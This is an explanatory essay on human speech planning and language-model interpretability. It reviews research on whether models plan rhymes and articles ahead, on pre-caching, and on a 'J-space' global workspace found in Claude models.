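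In another experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. About 40% picked the pair on the far right, and only 12% the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who explain their choices often just give a reason that sounds plausible. A stranger who hears about the situation will often suggest the same reason.

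These experiments count equally against Raemon's report that each step of his algebra came by quick association and against someone's insistence that she planned every word. But some self-reports are still useful. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, and that they know their own plans better than an observer does. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are attending to fairly well during a task, but that asking them afterwards why they did something is much less reliable. So the woman at the window can be trusted when she says that she wanted to mention the dog, but her account of how the sentence came together is unreliable.

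### Thought without language

Timing experiments can separate the stages of speech, but they can't show whether the brain uses the same machinery for language and reasoning. To investigate this, Fedorenko and her colleagues have studied brain scans of about 1,400 people. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024), which Fedorenko co-wrote, explains the method. A person in a scanner does a language task and another task, such as mathematics. The researchers find the areas that respond to language and check whether they also respond to the mathematics.

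The language network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes. Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that she had expected the opposite when she started, because sentences, mathematics and music all have parts nested within larger ones. She also said that the network responds as strongly to Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible one, and that it handles at most eight to ten words at a time.

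Fedorenko's account of speaking is close to Levelt's. A speaker starts with a "fuzzy thought", which comes from outside the language network. That network finds words and a structure for the thought, and other areas then plan the speech movements. She puts Broca's area among these planning areas because it is just as active for nonsense words as for real ones. This differs from the traditional view that Broca's area is a centre of language.

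Studies of stroke patients can show that people are able to reason without the language network, which scans alone can't do. A stroke that causes global aphasia destroys nearly all of a person's ability to speak and understand language. Mahowald and colleagues report that some people with aphasia this severe can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and cope with complicated social situations. Other patients may do worse, because a stroke can also damage areas outside the network. But if even a few patients reason well with almost no language, adults don't need language to reason.

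These patients had learned chess and arithmetic before they lost language, so their cases don't show whether anyone could acquire the same abilities without it. The cases are compatible with Buckner's evidence that inner speech helps with some tasks, because a person can find a sum easier with words and still be able to do it without them.

Fedorenko also told Quanta Magazine that the network is similar in many ways to early language models, which learned how words go together. But the network translates between words and thoughts that other parts of the brain supply, whereas a language model can produce many pages from a short prompt. The network also handles only ten words at a time, while today's models can take in a whole book.

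### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues apply the same division to language models. **Formal linguistic competence** is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. A person with this competence says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", matching the verb to "dogs" even though "bedroom" is closer, and knows that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. **Functional linguistic competence** is the ability to use language to do things in the world, such as explaining a proof, following a story or persuading a friend to help. It draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people, none of which is specific to language.

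The distinction is meant to prevent two mistakes. Listeners usually assume that fluent sentences come from a thinking person, which is a good rule for people but not for machines. They may also assume that a model that reasons badly is a poor model of language, when it may be an excellent one. In early 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that the leading models had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. More training text had greatly improved the models' grammar but had helped less consistently with reasoning, so developers were turning to reinforcement learning from human feedback and to separate modules. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is enough to master the form of a language, but not necessarily its use.

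The verdict on the models is now out of date, because a model that can disprove the unit distance conjecture has much more than grammar. The claim about training has held up better, since developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning to make models reason well. But this training usually changes the same network that learned to predict text, so the result is still a language model.

A more basic reply is that the human language network can leave arithmetic to other parts of the brain, but a language model in pre-training has no separate systems to rely on. Any ability that prediction requires, such as the factoring in Yudkowsky's example, has to develop inside the model. Mahowald and colleagues accept much of this. People put a great deal of their reasoning and knowledge into words, so a model can learn some of it from text, and they agree that language models acquire non-linguistic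 abilities. They consider it an open question how far text alone can take a model. The model may do work that the brain divides among several systems, so the shared word "language" is not a good reason to equate it with the language network.

They also suggest that a model which uses language as people do may need separate mechanisms for form and use. Engineers could build these as distinct modules, or the mechanisms could develop within a single network during training. Aphasia suggests a way to check this, which is to disable the parts of a model that handle grammar and see whether it can still do arithmetic. If it could, the model would contain something like the human division between language and thought, and only part of it would correspond to the language network.

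## Whether models plan before they write

Researchers can test LeCun's claim that language models "certainly can't plan" by recording a model's internal activity while it writes and changing that activity to see whether the words change too. Several teams have used these methods to check whether a model has a later word ready before it writes the words leading up to it.

### Why finding a future word is not enough

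The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from a model's activity. Researchers record the activity at some point in a text, note which word the model writes several tokens later, and train the probe to predict that word. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activity contains information about the later word.

A probe may be able to predict a model's later tokens from its current activity even if the model hasn't planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the number five steps ahead, but the model only has to add two each time. A model's activity can also contain information that the model never uses. In the same way, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, though the child doesn't use her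 bones to know her age.

Hanna and Ameisen used children's stories to show the problem. They gave models the opening sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For example, after an opening about Mia and her father polishing their car, a "small, curious fox" ran into the garage. They then used a probe to predict, from the activity at the end of the prompt, which of four common animals the model was about to mention. With Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

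They then replaced the activity at the last token of one prompt with the activity from another prompt that had led to a different animal. If that activity contained a plan, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change. Because they replaced the activity only at the last token, the experiment could have missed a plan that the model stored at several places in the prompt. But "small" and "curious" would suit a kitten or a mouse just as well, so the sentence doesn't seem to prepare for a fox.

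Replacing activity in this way, called patching, is one kind of intervention. Researchers can also set part of the activity to zero, or steer it by pushing it in a chosen direction. Interventions are stronger evidence than probes because they test causes. If changing the activity now changes a word six tokens later in the way researchers predicted, the activity can influence that word. However, a hard enough push can make a model write nonsense, or a word it would never otherwise write there. An intervention may therefore show that the activity can influence a word without showing that it normally does.

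### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Hanna and Ameisen accept that a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word or idea later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Latent planning is planning that never appears in the text. It requires the model to represent a later word in a way that both causes it to write that word and influences the words it writes before it. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stopped the model from writing "Austin", the first condition, called forward planning, would be met. But the second would not, because the next word is "is", which the model would write whatever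 the capital was called.

Their main example meets both conditions. A model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The obvious answer is "an accountant", but the model has to write "an" first, and that is right only if the next word begins with a vowel sound. By the chain rule of probability, if the noun had a 90% chance of being "accountant" and a 10% chance of being "bookkeeper", the correct probability for "an" would be 90%. A model can't get this right from the preceding words alone unless it somehow takes the noun into account.

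The test contained 458 such descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 105 needed "an". Hanna and Ameisen tried it on five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the much more common article in English. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The middle-sized models could usually identify the noun, since they wrote it when given the correct article. In a similar test with numbers, smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

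To see how the largest model produced "an" before "accountant", the researchers used transcoders, extra networks that break a model's activity down into features that each ideally respond to a single idea. At the word "is", a feature for "accountant" was already active. It strengthened other features that raised the probability of "an".

The interventions supported this account. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the coming noun, the models got worse at choosing "an". When they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed, it did much better. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither switching off nor boosting the noun features had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because a model doesn't need a plan to choose the more common word.

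There are two objections to calling this a plan. The first is that the feature for "accountant" might favour "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the noun features while holding all other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that the direct link accounts for little of it. The second objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the number determines the verb and the model shows much the same pattern. But the models did worse at choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and few planning features were active there. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for one task at a time instead of acquiring a general ability to plan.

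### A rabbit at the end of the line

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking only one word ahead, but rhyming can require looking ahead a whole line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

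The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line changed to one about "a powerful habit". They had expected the model to improvise by writing a sensible line and choosing only at the end a word that fitted both the sense and the rhyme.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The feature for "rabbit" strengthened features for comparisons, which favoured the word "like". Without "rabbit", the model no longer set up a comparison. Pushing the model towards "green" changed the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. This example therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, over a distance of several words.

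Lindsey and colleagues then injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the "green" version ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme with "light". One line with "rabbit" injected ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

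The 70% figure measures how well an injected word can take over a line, not how often Claude plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or their tools may have missed the plan. They also say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successful cases. The carrot couplet shows that a language model can plan a line, but not how often models do so.

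### The same test on other models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's parameters. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google. The model's next line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but they found no sign that the model had planned it. Features for the sound of "grab it" and for the idea of compulsion combined only at the last token to produce "habit".

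The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the program had to refer to the second item with the number 1. A feature for "1" was active a few tokens before the number was needed and helped to produce a comma, which left room for the instruction containing the number. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model improvised in other parts of the same programs. Since one model can evidently do both within a few lines, asking whether it plans may be too simple.

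Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on couplets, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model in their intervention experiments rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. It usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active, and the model then copied the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for example, it wrote a line about shadows that ended with "laid".

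The rhyme information was available earlier, though. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the altered line and the original, then had the model complete each while they pushed it towards the new rhyme. If the model had shaped the altered line for that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more easily there, but it did about equally well with both lines.

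The models showed hints of planning over shorter distances. Some features for "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted these features in a children's story, the model added "in the night" to a sentence about a girl who "saw a cat". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of such attempts produced a coherent sentence that both contained the chosen word and prepared for it.

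Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, after testing 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen-3 family. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the model's activity at the last word of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words in the middle as well as the rhyme.

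Researchers tested for backward planning by removing the first line. One model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". The researchers gave it back only "And stood for years, enduring every" and let it choose the last word again. If the model had chosen the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, "trick" or a similar word should come up more often than by chance. This happened with all the models. When the models answered questions, steering at the question mark also changed whether the answer contained "a" or "an" in all 23 models, before they reached the noun.

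The two teams disagree partly because they asked different questions. Maar and colleagues looked for any preparation above chance, which a few words near the end of a line could provide. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether an altered line suited its new rhyme better than the original line did. They kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme during the test, which may have hidden a small contribution from the line itself. They also admit that their search missed some rhyme features. The results are consistent if most models prepare a little for a rhyme, mostly late in the line. They don't support the claim that every model writes couplets the way Claude wrote the one about the rabbit.

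### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, directly tested whether probes and interventions lead to the same conclusion in three families of open models, Qwen-3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes at later tokens. The difference generally grew with model size. A researcher with only these results might conclude that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the line break.

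The interventions showed otherwise. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They copied activity from one into the other, either at the rhyme word or at the line break, and counted how often the second line took the other rhyme. These are the results when they replaced the activity in all layers at once:

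| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Replacing one layer at a time there made at most 63% of the new lines take the other rhyme. Up to about layer 30 of the model's 62, changing the rhyme word worked well and changing the line break didn't. After that, the pattern reversed. Just five attention heads, which move information between tokens, accounted for most of the transfer.

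In the other models, the line break apparently contained information about the rhyme that the models didn't use. The line break had picked it up from the rhyme word just before it, but the models went back to that word when they needed a rhyme. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, so size alone can't explain the difference, and Ma and Rui don't know what does. They used only five pairs of lines, and the peak effect in Gemma ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be explained by that variation.

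Where a model stores a rhyme doesn't determine whether it plans. A model that keeps referring back to "fright" could still choose its next words to lead up to "night". Gemma-3-27B may carry only a sound to the line break, without having chosen a word. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the stored rhyme shaped the middle of the line, so their result is good evidence of forward planning in one model but doesn't show whether the model also plans backward. Claude's "rabbit" is still the strongest case, because the researchers found a particular word and could see how it affected the line.

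### How far ahead in ordinary text

Couplets are a favourable test because, unlike most writing, the first line indicates what sort of word the model will need and roughly where. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text, and these got steadily worse at predicting words further ahead. At eight tokens, they did no better than guessing from word frequency. The rhyme word in the couplets was also about eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes did far better there. The models seem to hold information about a word that far ahead only when the task requires it.

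The models in this test always wrote their most probable next token, so the text so far determined the eighth token. The probes still couldn't detect it, which suggests that the models hadn't computed it yet, although a more powerful probe might have found some sign of it.

A model could also represent the general content of the next paragraph without having chosen its words. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Llama-3.2-3B by recording the model's internal activity at a paragraph break and trying to reconstruct the next paragraph from it. In one method, they copied the activity into a fresh run of the model with no other text and let it write. In another, they trained a simple map from the activity to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program turned back into words.

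On a measure of similarity in meaning, the map scored 0.55 and the copied activity 0.43. A paragraph written without any information scored 0.20, one written with the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, and one written with the whole preceding text scored 0.82. The activity at the break therefore helped about as much as a five-token hint, and it often revealed the general subject but few of the details. A similar attempt to recover an outline of the whole text did worse.

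In another experiment, even the subject of the next paragraph appeared late. The larger Gemma-2-9B wrote a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on another, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. Text decoded from the model's activity just before the break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The usual warning about probes applies, and a failure to decode a plan doesn't prove that none exists, but the results fit a model that mainly represents the paragraph it is writing.

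How far ahead a model plans depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial problems and measured how closely the activity before an answer was related to the activity at each later step. The relation fell to about a fifth of its initial strength within ten tokens when the models wrote sentences from an invented grammar, but it stayed strong for later steps when they wrote routes through a network of numbered points. On short routes, it was stronger for the second point along the way than for the first, as if the model worked backwards from the destination.

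Each network had two correct routes, and the models also kept traces of the one they didn't use. On short routes, the models' activity contained about six to eight times as much information about the unused correct route as about a false one. Considering more than one possibility is part of planning in the ordinary sense. However, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured statistical relations and didn't intervene, so the traces may not have influenced which route the models chose.

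### Preparing for later tokens or reusing present work

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes preparing for later tokens from doing work that happens to help with them. In **pre-caching**, the model computes something that is useless for the present token because it may help with a later one, as a cook might boil extra potatoes today to make a salad tomorrow. **Breadcrumbs** are results that the model computes for the present token anyway and that later turn out to be useful, like potatoes left over from dinner that the cook then uses in a salad.

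It may seem odd that training on the next token could produce pre-caching at all. The reason is that later tokens draw on activity from earlier positions. A change in the model's computation at position i affects the loss at that position and also the losses at all later positions:

training signal at position i = effect on loss i + effect on loss i+1 + … + effect on loss n

Ordinary training adjusts a model's computation at each token partly for its effect on the loss at later tokens, which rewards preparation. Wu and colleagues removed this influence, keeping only the effect on the present token's loss, and called the result myopic training. A model trained this way can still benefit from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the present token that also help predict later ones, but training doesn't reward it for preparing. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, preparation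 must matter.

The researchers first built a task where planning ahead should help. The model reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only repeats the current number, but occasionally it must multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. Computing ten sines at once is too hard for a small network, so it is better to compute each one when its number arrives. The ordinary model learned to do this, even when a sum came up at only 1% of positions and nine out of ten sines were never needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

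On real text, preparation mattered much less. A model the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Using earlier text therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit didn't depend on preparing for later tokens. In further tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the difference between the two kinds of training grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues no longer considered it negligible in the largest.

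These results don't contradict the "accountant" experiment, because pre-caching differs from latent planning. At the word "is", the model needs to represent "accountant" to choose the next token, "an". That representation is immediately useful and can be a breadcrumb for the noun, yet it also meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for a plan. A model that stores a sine for later, by contrast, is preparing but isn't choosing words to lead up to a goal. A myopic model could therefore do some planning, provided the plan helped with each token as it came.

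### A model's plan and a speaker's plan

In the best cases, a language model has a word or rhyme ready a few words before writing it, and sometimes nearly a whole line before. People prepare the wording of a sentence about as far ahead. An English speaker also has to know how the next word begins before saying "a" or "an". LeCun's claim that language models can't plan is therefore too strong. But the plans in these experiments are small, and they don't resemble working out how to get from New York to Paris.

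Larger models generally plan more, and forward planning improves before backward planning does. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training does little to train models to choose earlier words to suit a later one. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" regardless, so the model never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning it does, which might reward planning. Few of these experiments tested models with much reinforcement learning, and none tested the largest commercial models of 2026, so the results don't set an upper limit on how much models can plan.

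A person's plan also has a different starting point. The woman at the window wants to mention the dog before she looks for any words, whereas Claude's "rabbit" came from a carrot and a rhyme in the text it had just read. People also have to remember their plans as they talk, because they can't look back over everything they have said. A language model can use the whole text again at every token. It can therefore stay on a subject for ten pages, even if its activity contains no long-range plan, by repeatedly working out what should come next, much as a lecturer with good notes can give an hour's talk without having the last half-hour in mind.

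Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" available before it began the line, which looks a little like comparing options. A poet might do this deliberately, by listing rhymes and crossing some out, and could describe the process afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues' couplet experiment didn't test whether Claude could report its choice, and information can affect a model's words without being in its J-space, the set of representations it is ready to put into words. On present evidence, Claude's plan to use "rabbit" is closer to the preparation that speakers don't notice than to the poet's list. This supports comparing a language model to the unconscious assembly of speech, but only if we accept that assembling speech includes some planning. An engineer who adds a separate planner to a language model would be adding longer plans, since the model already makes some short ones.

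## Automatic and deliberate processing inside one model

The woman at the window knew she wanted to mention the dog, but she didn't know how she found the words. A language model might have a similar division between processing it can report and processing it can't, or all its processing might be like her word-finding. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for this division in Anthropic's Claude models. Its main idea comes from a theory about the human brain.

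### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A very small shared store, the global workspace, connects them. When information enters this store, the brain broadcasts it to all the processors. A driver whose brain broadcasts the sound of a siren can mention it, remember it, work out where it is coming from and pull over. On this theory, the broadcast makes the sound conscious, in the sense of conscious access.

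Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version of the theory they helped develop, in which neurons with long fibres do the broadcasting. They look for two signs of it in the brain, ignition and a bottleneck. In ignition, activity suddenly spreads across the brain and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after a strong enough stimulus, while a weaker stimulus causes only a local response that soon dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, with few intermediate responses. The bottleneck is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

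Dehaene and Naccache distinguish this global availability of information from self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself, such as how likely it is to be wrong. A system could share information well internally and still have little information about how it works.

### Reading the words a model is ready to say

People show that they have access to information mainly by reporting it, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activity that makes a model ready to say something. The activity at each token is a long list of numbers, which the model converts into token scores only after the last layer. The numbers in the middle layers are harder to interpret because later layers transform them further.

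The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates what the later layers usually do:

1. Take the activity at one layer and one token. Calculate how a tiny change in each number would change the numbers after the last layer, both at that token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. Do the same throughout 1,000 ordinary texts and average the tables.
3. Multiply the activity of interest by the average table, and convert the result into token scores as the model does after its last layer.
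4. Sort the tokens by score.

In symbols, with h(ℓ, t) for the activity at layer ℓ and token t,

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

scores = W × norm(J(ℓ) × h(ℓ, t))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and W is the model's own table for turning activity into scores.

Averaging separates words that the model is generally ready to produce from words that matter in only one context. Suppose one pattern of activity raises the score of "Paris" by 10 in one text and has no effect in nine others, while a second pattern raises it by 3 in all ten. The averages are 1 and 3, so the lens links "Paris" more strongly to the second pattern.

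The words on the resulting list don't have to appear in the text or come next. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers. Given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens's top word in layers 22 to 24 was "spiders". The logit lens, an older tool that skips the Jacobian and treats every layer as if it were the last, showed "spider" only after layer 26.

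The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the model's activity. J-space is the set of patterns that the researchers can build by adding together positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. With invented numbers, the activity at one moment might be

activity = 0.9 × "spider" + 0.6 × "legs" + 0.3 × "web" + remainder

The three named terms make up the part in J-space. The limit of 25 directions is needed because enough directions combined could reproduce almost any pattern. The same units carry both the J-space part and the remainder, so J-space isn't a separate region of the network. It accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

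### Silent calculation

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was high on their lens's list just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" direction with "Rugby", and Claude said rugby. This isn't very surprising, because they had built the lens to find activity that affects what the model says.

The researchers therefore also recorded the model's whole representation of each concept, without using the lens, and split it into the part inside J-space, which held only 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part put the new answer among the model's five most probable tokens in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest at equal strength did so in only 5% of trials, and in none when they kept the concept from re-entering J-space.

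Other experiments tested whether J-space does more than supply reports. In one, Claude had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. Claude copied the sentence correctly and wrote neither number. When told to ignore a subject, Claude represented it less than when told to think about it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it. People who try not to think of a white bear also find it hard to suppress the thought.

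To find out whether such intermediate results affect the answer, the researchers changed them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude normally continues with 8. After they swapped the intermediate result "spider" for "ant", it continued with 6. Over 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect at a depth about 17% earlier than swapping the number. The two depths should have been the same if the "spider" direction had simply contained some of the number eight.

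When Opus 4.5 was given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order before the model had written a token. These are three steps of reasoning, each using the result of the last, which contradicts LeCun's view that producing a single token involves no reasoning. Planned rhymes also appeared in Sonnet 4.5's J-space, so a plan like Claude's "rabbit" may be more accessible than the couplet experiment could show.

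A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the main example is a swap of "France" for "China" that changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, which covered 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries worked best and swaps between number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens doesn't find the directions it uses for them.

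### Using the same fact with and without J-space

The clearest evidence of a division comes from tasks that need the same fact but use it differently. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages without naming the language, then swapped the language in J-space. These are the results for a Spanish passage after they replaced "Spanish" with "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
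|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

In the last task, Claude still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage, even though its J-space now labelled the surrounding Spanish as French. The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" was in J-space during all the tasks, but only some of them depended on it.

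By contrast, the character count that Claude uses to place line breaks entered J-space only when Claude was asked about it. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, no numbers appeared in J-space, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt, and Claude answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, Claude wrote "F", or "S" after the swap, and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never wrote one. Eleven passages gave much the same results.

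In the line-break task, Claude resembles someone who climbs the stairs at home without counting them but could count them if asked. The count guides what the model does without being available for report, but Claude can bring it into J-space when a question requires it. Blindsight is similar in that information guides behavior without being available for report, but a blindsight patient can't become aware of that information by trying.

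The researchers then suppressed J-space more broadly by removing the ten strongest directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Most predictions of ordinary text hardly changed, but with the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 could still judge the sentiment of a text, find an answer in a passage and do multiple-choice tests about as well as before. It did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summaries, analogies, translation and sonnets. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

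Mahowald and colleagues suggested disabling a model's grammar to see whether its reasoning survived. This experiment did roughly the reverse, and the grammar survived. But Anthropic overstates the result when it writes in its summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Claude did almost as well as before on multiple-choice exams, which can be hard, but worse at translation, which a fluent bilingual may find effortless.

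Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't always match intuition, and suggest that "automatic" could mean whatever a model can do without J-space. But then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need J-space. The Spanish and line-length experiments are stronger evidence, because before seeing the results, most people would call continuing a text automatic and naming its language a report.

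### Comparing J-space with the human workspace

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They see parallels with the human workspace in that the contents of J-space are reportable, few in number, useful for many tasks and unnecessary for routine ones. Its connections also suit broadcasting, since in the middle layers the next stage of processing amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Nobody designed the model to have such a store, and it was already present after pre-training, before Anthropic trained the model to act as an assistant.

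The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented while the research was still under way, and the Anthropic team added experiments in response. To test for all-or-none entry, the team blended the model's input codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activity followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it settled close to one country or the other. This looks like ignition, but choosing between two strong signals is different from a single faint signal suddenly becoming available. Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

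J-space typically has about 25 active words, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But the words overlap in meaning. After Claude read "shark", for example, the active words included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache suggest thinking of the contents as one state of mind. Holding a concept in mind also made Claude somewhat worse at arithmetic, as it would a person, though it isn't known whether the limits are really alike.

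**Recurrence** is a bigger difference. Loops in the brain can keep a thought active and develop it over many cycles, whereas a model's activity goes through the layers only once per token. The layers allow several steps in a row, as in the sum that ended in 49, and each new token starts another pass. But a person can think about a chess move in silence for ten minutes, while a model that needs more steps than it has layers must write something down and read it back. However, the model can look up earlier activity through attention, so it has less need to keep information in its workspace from one moment to the next.

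Dehaene and Naccache also point out that Claude has no body that occupies a place and produces pain or pleasure, and no lasting memory of events, because a conversation doesn't change its connections. They doubt it has any sense of being the same self over time.

Both neuroscientists think conscious access is all there is to consciousness, so they take the parallels as evidence of some degree of consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

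### What the lens may miss

The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that fit into one token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name might not appear at all. The lens produces a list of words but doesn't show how they relate, so "dog", "chase" and "postman" could mean that the dog is chasing the postman or that the postman is chasing the dog. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens also finds little in the first third of the layers, either because nothing reportable is there or because it can't read those layers. The researchers don't know what causes information to enter J-space.

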